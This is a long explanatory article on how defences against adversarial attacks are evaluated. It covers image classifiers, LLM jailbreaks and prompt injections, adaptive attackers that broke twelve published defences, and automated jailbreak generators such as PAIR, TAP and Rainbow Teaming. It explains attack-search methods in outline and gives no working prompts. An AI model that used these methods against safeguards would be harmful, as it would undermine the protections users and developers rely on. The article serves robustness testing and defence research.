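# Using language models to generate new attacks, and testing defences against attacks nobody has listed

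## Attack lists, robustness scores and what it means to go beyond the list

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is an input designed to make the system go wrong. A defence is anything developers add to prevent this, such as extra training, a filter on the inputs or a second model that screens the answers. Testers usually judge a defence by running a fixed set of named attacks, called an attack list, and reporting how often the system still behaves correctly. Real attackers aren't limited to the list. Testers can now go beyond it too by having a language model generate new attacks, which is called open-vocabulary attack generation. How much this adds to a test depends on what a score against a list measures.

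### A panda, a spam message and some vocabulary

The best-known adversarial input is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel by an amount too small to see, about the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). To choose the shifts, they computed the gradient, which shows the direction in which changing each pixel raises the classifier's error, and took one small step that way. They explain the effect with a linear model. If it has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, then steps of size ε, all in the right direction, move the output by ε*mn*, so with enough pixels, invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output.

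Spammers do something similar with text, rewording an advertisement until it passes the filter while keeping the offer clear to a human reader. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, count this among the field's early, well-defined problems, because anyone can check whether the filter got it wrong.

In a jailbreak, the user gets a chatbot to produce something that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's intentions, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's.

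No system resists an attacker who can do anything, so a test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know, what resources they may use and what counts as success. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that even researchers who don't care about security should state one, because without it no experiment could contradict the claim that a defence works. For image classifiers, the limit on changes is often a single number. A typical limit is 8/255, which means that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

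Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, which may include probabilities or be just the final answer. Carlini and his co-authors tell defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works.

Testers of language models mostly report an attack success rate, which can be a share of attempts or a share of goals. Suppose an attacker makes 10 attempts at each of 50 goals, and 25 of the 500 attempts succeed, spread over 20 different goals. The success rate is 5% of attempts and 40% of goals. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 5% will think the defence is much stronger than a reader who sees only the 40%.

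### What a score against a list measures

Write *A* for the attack list, *f* for the system under test, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the test inputs, with correct answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Accuracy against the list is the share of inputs on which the system stays right under every attack in *A*:

$$\mathrm{acc}_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

The bracket is worth 1 if the system answers correctly after attack *a* and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum drops to 0 as soon as one attack works, so each input has to survive the whole list. (Doing nothing counts as an attack too; an input that the system gets wrong anyway is already lost.)

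The set of all attacks that the threat model permits includes every attack in *A*, provided those attacks obey the threat model. A minimum over a larger set can only be equal or lower, so accuracy against a list is an upper bound on accuracy under all permitted attacks. For the same reason, adding an attack to the list can never raise the score. If a listed attack breaks the threat model's rules, however, it could push the score below the true value.

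Suppose a system handles 100 inputs correctly when nobody attacks it, and a tester tries a list of three attacks that break 10, 15 and 5 of them. Some inputs are broken by more than one attack, so the list breaks 22 different inputs in total, and the tester reports a robustness score of 78%. Then somebody tries an attack that was not on the list, and it breaks 40 of the remaining 78. The true score is at most 38%, and it may be lower still because other untried attacks could break more inputs. The tester could not have predicted this drop from the results of the first three attacks.

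The count of 22 also matters, because a tester who used only the strongest single attack would have reported 85%. This is why Carlini and his co-authors ask for results for each input rather than for each attack.

The tester can't put an error bar on the 78% as they could for ordinary accuracy, where a few hundred random inputs give a decent estimate of the average. The list isn't a random sample of attacks, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing any failure, but someone who is looking for the failure may find it.

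AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is probably the clearest example of a good attack list. It runs four attacks on image classifiers with all settings fixed in advance, and counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two of them follow gradients with an automatic step size, a third (FAB) looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the Square Attack searches at random using only the model's output scores. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent defence papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 images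 per model.

One of those 49 models used k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. As a result, tiny changes in the input make the output jump, and the gradient is almost useless to an attacker.

| Attack on the k-Winners-Take-All model | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28 |
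| Gradient attack, standard objective | 39.99 |
| Gradient attack, alternative objective | 32.34 |
| FAB | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 20.44 |
| All four together | 18.50 |
| Figure reported by the defence's designers | 52.4 |

FAB broke nothing, so a tester whose list contained only FAB would have called the defence perfect. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than both gradient attacks. This is a warning sign, because an attacker with more information should not do worse.

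Even the 18.50% figure seems to have been too high. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) built an attack around how the defence worked. They estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, which smooths out the jumps. The attack cut accuracy to 0.16% on a model whose designers had claimed 50.0%. This may not have been the same trained copy that Croce and Hein attacked, so the gap between 18.50% and 0.16% only roughly measures what the listed attacks missed.

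The gap is not always so wide. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy any known attack has reached. For the top three entries against the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the two figures differ by at most 0.06 points. However, the leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop for every input, because standard attacks tend to fail on these without the model being any safer. The close agreement has therefore been tested only on the kind of defence that the list suits. Like the AutoAttack figure, the lowest known accuracy is also an upper bound on the model's true robustness, since a new attack could lower it.

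Estimating the true accuracy also requires a lower bound. Certification provides one by proving mathematically that no permitted change can alter the answer on a given input. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack figure of 93.96%, so the true accuracy lies between the two. Bounds this close are rare. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is intractable in general, and that proven lower bounds are often far below the real accuracy, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind. For language models, Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled guarantees, because nobody has defined the set of attacks that a proof would have to rule out.

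### How testers came to build attacks for each defence

An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, and researchers took about three years to make such attacks a normal part of testing. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten of the methods they tested for detecting doctored images, mostly by giving the attack a new objective to optimise. A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial inputs, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist that made adaptive attacks a basic requirement, and they asked readers not to follow it mindlessly. Tramèr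 and colleagues reported that the share of defences tested adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but they still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they picked. Many designers had reused an attack that once defeated an older defence, without asking what their own would need. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in 2025 in 12 defences for language models. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs by themselves) have since put that in doubt.

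Athalye and colleagues point to an asymmetry behind this record between attackers, who have to find only one way in, and defenders, who have to show that there isn't any. A defence should therefore hold against future attacks within its threat model, even though nobody can list them in advance.

### What can be new about an attack

The practice of generating unlisted attacks has no settled name. One name, "open vocabulary", comes from computer vision, where older systems could only recognise the categories that people had labelled in the training data. The survey *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (2023) uses the phrase for systems that recognise categories beyond those labels. Another survey, *Vision Generalist Model* (2025), traces this kind of learning to object detection, though the phrase is a little older, since *Natural Vocabulary Emerges from Free-Form Annotations* (2019) cites a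 2018 paper with "open-vocabulary" in its title. When the phrase is applied to attacks, the attack list takes the place of the list of labels. Other writers call the practice automated red teaming, automated adversarial discovery, strategy evolution or autoresearch, and these terms don't all mean quite the same thing. Much of the confusion is about which of four things has to be new.

1. **A new input.** The method is known and only its product is new: another doctored photograph, another rewording of a prompt. Any attack program turns these out by the thousand.
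2. **A new strategy.** The idea that makes the input work is different. For chatbots, Rando and colleagues mention giving the model a persona, spreading a request over many turns of conversation, and social engineering of the kind that works on people.
3. **A new algorithm within the same threat model.** The procedure that searches for inputs is different, while the permitted changes stay as they were. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues on k-Winners-Take-All belongs here, since every colour value still moved by at most 8/255.
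4. **A new kind of change.** The attacker alters something that the threat model never mentioned. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built attacks out of simulated fog, simulated snow, visual noise and distortions of the JPEG encoding, and tried them on classifiers whose designers had prepared for small pixel changes.

Attacks at levels 1 to 3 can all lower the upper bound on the true score, because they stay inside the permitted set. In practice, testers rarely learn much more from a new input made with a listed method than they already knew from the list. A new algorithm can reduce a score from 50% to nearly zero.

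Level 4 does not change the score. Carlini and colleagues argue that if designers promise robustness to one kind of change up to a stated size, an attack that uses another kind is useful research but does not break the defence. That is fair to the designers but less reassuring to whoever has to deploy the system, as results from Kang and colleagues show. They scored models on a scale where 100 means doing as well as a model trained against the attack being tested. A classifier trained against pixel changes of up to 4 steps per colour value scored 72.1 against that type of attack and averaged 42.3 against six other types. Ordinary training averaged only 14.0 against those six, so the defence did carry over to some extent. But training with changes of up to 16 steps raised the score on the familiar attack to 89.1 while lowering the average on the others to 37.5.

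The scale is harder to apply to chatbots. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers nearly always let the attacker type anything. If any text is allowed, there is little room for a new kind of change except tampering with the model's weights or using another medium. Most of what is new will therefore be a strategy or an algorithm, and people can disagree about whether it is really new, or even whether it is an attack. For example, if a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but doesn't reveal a weakness. Rando and colleagues find no universal standard for which inputs count as "valid" or "novel".

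## What published attack lists leave out

A tester who adopts a published attack list inherits its gaps. One way to find them is to sort all known attacks into a grid and see which cells contain none of the list's attacks. Iyer, Jamshidi and two colleagues, all at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, did this for attacks on language models in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026).

### Sorting 932 papers into 24 cells

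The team collected 932 research papers, written between 2023 and April 2026, from a public database of language-model vulnerabilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, read each paper and extracted every named attack that works on a finished model, excluding attacks on the training process. It found 6,366 mentions, which the team merged into 2,521 attack groups.

Much of the merging combined different names for the same attack. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a white-box algorithm that uses the target model's gradients to search for jailbreaks, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another program that writes jailbreaks, appears under 11 names in 259 papers. A list can therefore look varied while containing the same attack several times, and a "new" attack may be an old one renamed.

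The team then placed the groups in a taxonomy of 507 entries, whose structure they had designed. They matched about 5% of the groups to entries by identical or nearly identical names. For the rest, Gemini compared the attack's description with those of the entries and picked the closest.

Only 401 of the taxonomy's 507 entries contain an attack from the 932 papers. Iyer and colleagues added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do. These include instructions hidden in audio and in calendar invitations. Adding them is sensible in an audit, since a catalogue of published attacks omits unpublished ones, but it means that 507 is not a count of demonstrated attacks.

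The team then placed each entry in a matrix. Its four rows are the attacker's possible targets, taken from STRIDE, a checklist of threats that software engineers use. An attack that succeeds when the model writes something harmful goes in the row for harmful output, and one that needs the model to act, for instance by calling a tool, goes in the row for hijacked tools. The six columns are techniques, each defined by the layer of defence it gets past. For example, obfuscation attacks would fail against a model that could decode every disguise, and indirect-injection attacks would fail against a model that never confused outside data with its user's instructions.

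Finally, the team read the documentation of three published benchmarks and marked the cells that each one tests. HarmBench (H) has 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours. InjecAgent (I, 1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (A, 629 cases) test prompt injection against agents, language models that can use tools such as email. The table shows the number of taxonomy entries in each cell and the letters of the benchmarks that cover it.

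| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio, video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Leaked data | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, the three main benchmarks (HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 without the two that are only partly covered. The team also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which add no cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares none with either, although Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common.

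The 25% figure gives every cell the same weight. The covered cells contain about 80% of the taxonomy's entries, because researchers have mostly studied what the benchmarks test. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because a neglected threat isn't necessarily a small one. This is reasonable, though neither figure measures how likely a deployed system is to meet these attacks. Both figures also treat a cell as covered even when a benchmark tests only a small part of it. HarmBench gets full credit for the persuasion cell, which has 108 entries, with only five methods.

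The empty bottom row is probably the most useful finding. One published attack, OverThink, made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens (the word fragments that users pay for) while their answers stayed correct. Another, ThinkTrap, used five requests a minute to cut a service's throughput to 1% of capacity. All six benchmarks score only the content of answers, so a tester could add OverThink to any of them and still record no failure. To fill the row, testers would also have to measure tokens, delay and cost.

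Whether an empty cell is a gap depends on the tester's threat model. The empty column on the right matters less to someone testing a hosted chatbot against attacks by its users, because several of the attacks in that column need access to the model's weights, which those users don't have.

### How far to trust the matrix

Gemini, a language model, did most of the sorting, so Iyer and colleagues checked its work. Human reviewers judged 92.0% of a sample of 200 classifications correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.4% to 95.0%. That figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. One of the two annotators accepted 92% of Gemini's choices, while the other accepted only 72%, usually rejecting a choice because a more specific entry was available. The two annotators also sorted 115 attacks independently and chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 re-sorted the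 200 attacks and chose the same row as Gemini for 94.5%, the same cell for 80.5% and the same entry for 63.0%.

The counts in the table are therefore approximate. However, the team mapped the benchmarks by hand, and sorting errors would not put a benchmark in the bottom row.

The extraction step worries me more than the sorting would suggest to a casual reader.

An expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks, of which Gemini had extracted 76. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, and some appeared in the same paragraph as famous attacks that it had extracted. Such errors matter most in an audit of omissions. The database is also incomplete, containing 8 of the 26 relevant papers cited in an independent survey. Iyer and colleagues reply that the techniques in the 18 missing papers had all entered the taxonomy through other papers, but that check only works for techniques that somebody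 else had already cited.

The matrix also has a fixed set of rows and columns, so it can show an empty cell but not a missing row or column. Attacks that fitted none of the entries were dropped from the dataset. This removed 161 groups, 41 of which were claimed to be new. The team reviewed them by hand, found that most were umbrella terms or out of scope, and concluded that none needed a new category. That may well be right, but a new mechanism could easily go unnoticed in one of the 60 catch-all entries that each hold ten or more techniques. The largest, for altered images, holds 126.

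The taxonomy has no entries for leaking data through indirect injection, and Iyer and colleagues describe this empty cell in their table as a gap in the literature. But InjecAgent, published in 2024, contains 544 test cases of this kind. The cell is empty because of how the taxonomy sorts attacks. The team acknowledges a similar problem with disrupting a service using images or video, where known attacks were placed in neighbouring cells. An empty cell is therefore a reason to search for attacks, but the search may find ones that are already known.

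The method is still worth copying for a single list. A tester can mark each attack on a grid by its target and technique rather than its name. For each empty cell, they ask whether the threat model rules it out and whether the test would detect a successful attack there. They will have to repeat this, because papers from July 2025 to April 2026 presented 616 attacks as new.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

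Auditing which categories of attack a list covers can't show how much a gap matters, and it can miss gaps within a covered category. Nasr and colleagues measured both when they attacked 12 published defences, mostly on HarmBench and AgentDojo. They used the kinds of attack these benchmarks already cover, but tuned them to each defence.

All their attackers followed the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and adjusting. Three were automated:

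- The gradient attacker was GCG, which they used against only one defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It had read the method section of the defence's paper, and it got five tries per session and 32 sessions per test item. Its weights changed along the way to favour what had worked.
- The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write variations on earlier attempts, while another model rated them from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

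The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

In the table below, the fixed-attack rates for the eight defences tested on AgentDojo come from the team's own runs with one standard injection template. The rates for the other four defences appear only in a chart, which Willison (2025) converted to numbers in *Prompt injection*.

| Defence | What it does | Automated attacker | Success of fixed attacks (%) | Success of adaptive attacks (%) |
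|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | 28 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | 21 | 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning, gradient | 0 | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 8 | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 62 | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on attacks | Search | 5 | 96 |
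| Protect AI | Detects attacks with a second model | Search | 15 | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Detects attacks with a second model | Search | 26 | 94 |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a second model | Search | 0 | 71 |
| Model Armor | Detects attacks with a second model | Search | 28 | 90 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret signal | Reinforcement learning | 0 | 80 |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Search | 0 | 89 |

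Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The rates in the fixed-attack column are higher, partly because the team re-ran the tests on other models. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported 2%, and the re-run gave 5%. Fixed attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence and 28% of the time with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting was hardly helping even before anybody adapted the attacks. (For Model Armor, the chart shows 0% where the detailed results have 28%.) The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest for PIGuard and MELON, which stopped every fixed attack on Gemini but let through 71% and 89% of the adaptive ones.

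Nasr and colleagues say they did not need a fundamentally new attack for this. The fixed tests mainly lacked effort aimed at the particular defence. Information about the defence also helped. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any such information and 95% of the time with full details.

The figures should not be used to rank the defences, because the defences faced different benchmarks and attackers. For Data Sentinel, the 80% is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do. The twelve also don't represent all defences. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside data, because those designs would have blocked their attack in most scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks.

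Later work also suggests that not every defence falls. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026)

ran an adaptive attacker against nine set-ups that were meant to protect secrets. As *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports, every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks weren't a random sample, so the result doesn't translate into a failure rate, but it is much better evidence than a zero against a fixed list.

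People did better than the search program overall. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in each. However, this compares a single run of the program with a crowd. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. The gap may also have narrowed since 2025, because the program's ideas came from a language model and newer models are better attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) compared attackers from Gemini Flash 3.6 to the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon, and the defending models resisted less as the attacker improved.

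### ImageNet-UA and unforeseen changes to images

Image classifier researchers had faced a related problem years earlier, with attacks outside the threat model. In August 2019, Kang and colleagues introduced fog, snow, noise and JPEG attacks, which grew into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen adversaries".

A 2023 version by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Eight form the core test, including one that overlays wood grain and one that scatters coloured polygons over the picture. Designers may use the other eleven to tune their defences, but they may not train on the core attacks. The main score is the average accuracy under the core attacks.

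| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy under small pixel changes (%) | Average under the eight core attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained with a limit on each pixel's change | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained with a limit on the total change | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

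Training against pixel changes gives some protection against the unforeseen attacks, but not much. The usual test also ranks some models in the wrong order. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network, classifies no images correctly under small pixel changes, yet under the core attacks it scores almost twice as high as the ResNet-50 trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The networks differ in much more than their defences, so this isn't a clean comparison of training methods, but someone choosing a classifier would face the same comparison.

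Because the score is an average, it is more lenient than a test that requires the model to classify each image correctly under every attack. The ResNet-50 with a score of 10.0 classifies 23.9% of images correctly under the wood-grain attack and 0.7% under the polygon attack. An attacker who could choose would use the polygons, so the model's accuracy against all eight attacks together is at most 0.7%.

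### What a fixed list is still good for

ImageNet-UA is itself a fixed list. Kaufmann and colleagues made it because earlier papers had tested their defences on different attacks, which made the results hard to compare. The best argument for fixed benchmarks in general is that when every defence faces the same attacks, a difference in score reflects the defences and not the skill of whoever tested them. Fixed tests are also easy to repeat after every change to a system.

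The results of adaptive tests can depend heavily on the choice of cases and attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used 420 cases for its fixed attacks but only 40 for its adaptive ones, because running them all would have cost too much. The 40 came from cases already known to be vulnerable. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that had looked strong, but some of the gap between fixed and adaptive results may come from this choice of cases. Results also varied with the attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. On one set of 80 scenarios, an existing attack program broke 2 and the paper's own broke 6 with a modest budget.

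Nasr and colleagues ran both a fixed attack and a search on the same scenarios, so their results allow a rough check of whether a fixed attack at least ranks defences in the right order. For the seven add-on defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two rankings were roughly the same. PIGuard and MELON did best under both, and Spotlighting was last or joint last. Model Armor moved the most, from joint last under the fixed attack to joint third under the search.

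On GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time with every defence and also with none, so it could not be used to compare the defences. Under the search, success ranged from 47% with Spotlighting to 81% with Protect AI. Spotlighting, the weakest of the seven defences on Gemini, was the strongest on this model. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence. As models learn to resist old attacks, more lists will become unable to distinguish between defences.

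Even when the fixed attack ranks models in the right order, the measured gaps between them can be badly wrong. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections. The fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time on the original and 5% on the trained version, while the search succeeded 100% and 96% of the time. The training did slow the attacker down, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37, but it gave far less protection than a buyer would have expected from the fixed test.

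Scores on a published attack list are also comparable only if designers haven't prepared for the attacks on it. Nasr and colleagues point out that many designers use known attacks while building their defences, so a good score may partly reflect that preparation. *PIArena* (2026), a common platform for testing such defences, supports this suspicion with its finding that defences that did well on one benchmark often failed on others.

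A fixed list is therefore useful for rejecting weak defences and for noticing when an update has broken something, but it doesn't help much in choosing between defences that all score near zero, which is the choice most buyers now face. Willison calls fixed example attacks an almost useless way to evaluate these defences. That seems too harsh given the Gemini results, though it fits the GPT-5 Mini results.

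Results stay largely comparable if testers fix the scenarios and let the attacks vary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes this for defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. Its protocol keeps AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 security cases and adds an attacker who knows the defence's policy. *AutoDojo* also generates its own injections, and it achieved a substantial success rate against most of the defences that had suppressed the fixed attack. It sometimes succeeded less often than the fixed attack against weak defences, because it had to avoid repeating known injections. Testers can correct for this by running both attacks and counting a scenario as broken if either succeeds. For a fair comparison, they also have to test every defence with the same attacking model, the same number of queries and the same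 knowledge of how the defence works.

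## Choosing what the language model is allowed to write

A tester who wants a language model to write unlisted attacks has to choose a search space, which is everything the model is allowed to write or change. In a narrow space the model can only adjust the settings of known attacks, while in a wide one it can rewrite the program that produces the attacks. A wider space contains more attacks, but it takes longer to search and produces more odd results for the tester to check.

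| What the generator may change | What it can produce | What it can't produce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings of known attacks | Stronger versions of those attacks | A new idea | Repeated test runs |
| Choice and order of fixed building blocks | New combinations, fitted to one defence | Anything that needs a missing block | Computing time, and the work of building the blocks |
| The wording of single prompts | New inputs | A new way of searching | Queries to the target, often afresh for every goal |
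| A library of strategies described in words | New strategies and mixtures of old ones | Changes to how the program picks and combines strategies | A long learning phase |
| The whole attack program | Anything that runs as code | Anything the test set-up forbids | A coding agent, and more checking |

### Building blocks

Researchers were recombining attacks before language models could write them. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) splits attacks on text-processing models into four components. A goal function defines success, such as a changed label. Constraints rule out changes that would break the grammar or alter the meaning. A transformation proposes changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and a search method decides which to try. In one example, an attack called TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless" in a film review, and the classifier's output changed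 from 99% positive to 100% negative.

Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from a shared set of components. Eight of the 16 used versions of the same search method, so the attacks were less varied than their names suggested. The shared components also make new attacks easier to build. To use TextFooler against a translation system, a researcher only has to write a new goal function and can keep the other three components.

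A person still had to choose the combination. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) left that choice to a search program that attacks image classifiers. The program chooses from eight attack algorithms and their settings, a range of objectives for the attack to optimise, and ways of altering a copy of the network to make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer that hides the gradient. It first tries each alteration with a standard attack. Then it assembles a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one for the images on which the earlier ones failed. To choose an attack, it tries 64 configurations on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats.

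Yao and colleagues ran this search on 24 defences and compared it with AutoAttack's fixed set of four attacks. For ten of the defences, the search broke 3.0% to 50.8% more images. For the other 14, it did about as well as AutoAttack, usually in less time. It hardly changed the results for five leading models from RobustBench, which fits with how closely AutoAttack matches the best known attacks on that leaderboard. Some of the gain came from tuning settings alone. Four older attacks, once tuned, were on average 5.5% stronger than the best of the four with its default settings.

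The search was a partial answer to Tramèr and colleagues, who had ruled out automating adaptive attacks. A program can do some of the tailoring if it has the right parts. Yao and colleagues checked what happens when a part is missing by comparing their results with three attacks that experts had built by hand:

- On a version of k-Winners-Take-All, the hand-built attack had cut accuracy to 0.16%. With the slope-estimating technique behind it removed from the blocks, the search still got accuracy down to 2.31%.
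- On a defence that detects doctored images, the hand-built attack left 0% and the search left 3.07%.
- On another detector, the designers' own best attack left 31.6%. The search lacked one of its ingredients but reached 26.87% when allowed a sequence of eight attacks.

These gaps are small, and in the last case the search did better than the experts. The time limit mattered more than the missing parts. On k-Winners-Take-All with a smaller limit on pixel changes, the search reduced accuracy to 63.56% under the usual limit of a few seconds per image, and to 17.70% when each attack could take 30 seconds. The longer search took about 26 hours on one graphics card, while the quickest searches took under an hour. A test report that gives the search space but not the time limit is therefore incomplete.

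Yao and colleagues wrote that full automation could not produce truly new attacks and that experts would have to keep adding blocks, which was a fair description of the field in 2021.

### Prompts, archives and strategy libraries

A language model generator no longer needs a stock of parts, because it can write the attack in ordinary words. The simplest method is to have it revise one prompt at a time. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge (the model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded) scores the result. The attacker then uses the answer and the score to revise the prompt. The attacker's instructions come in three fixed versions, based on logical argument, appeals to authority and role play. For each of 100 harmful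 goals, PAIR ran 30 separate conversations of up to three tries. It achieved 88% of the goals on Vicuna, an open-weight model, at a cost of less than $0.03 per success, but only 4% on Llama-2 and none on Claude 2.1.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) added branching and pruning. At each step, its program, TAP, writes several variations, drops those that a second model rates as unlikely to work, sends the rest to the target and continues from the best. On GPT-4 it achieved 90% of the goals with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 for PAIR. On GPT-4 Turbo, removing branching cut TAP's success rate from 84% to 48%, whereas removing pruning mainly increased the number of queries. The search attacker that Nasr and colleagues used against 12 defences also belongs to this family. PAIR and TAP start from scratch for each goal, so they can't reuse a trick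 that worked on an earlier one. They also stop at the first success, which is suitable for measuring a success rate but less suited to finding out how many different attacks work.

Keeping an archive of varied prompts addresses the second problem. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used a grid of ten categories of harm by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far. At every step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit another, with preference given to cells whose current prompt is weak, and a judge decides whether the new prompt should replace the existing one. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked on two Llama models. This is a share of the best prompts, so it can't be compared with PAIR's share of goals. The program also discards any rewrite that is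 too similar to its parent. Without this filter the rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the program reused a few strong ones in many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are fixed in advance. The program can therefore fill the tester's grid but can't add new categories to it, a weakness it shares with a taxonomy of known attacks. *RainbowPlus* (2025) continues this line of work.

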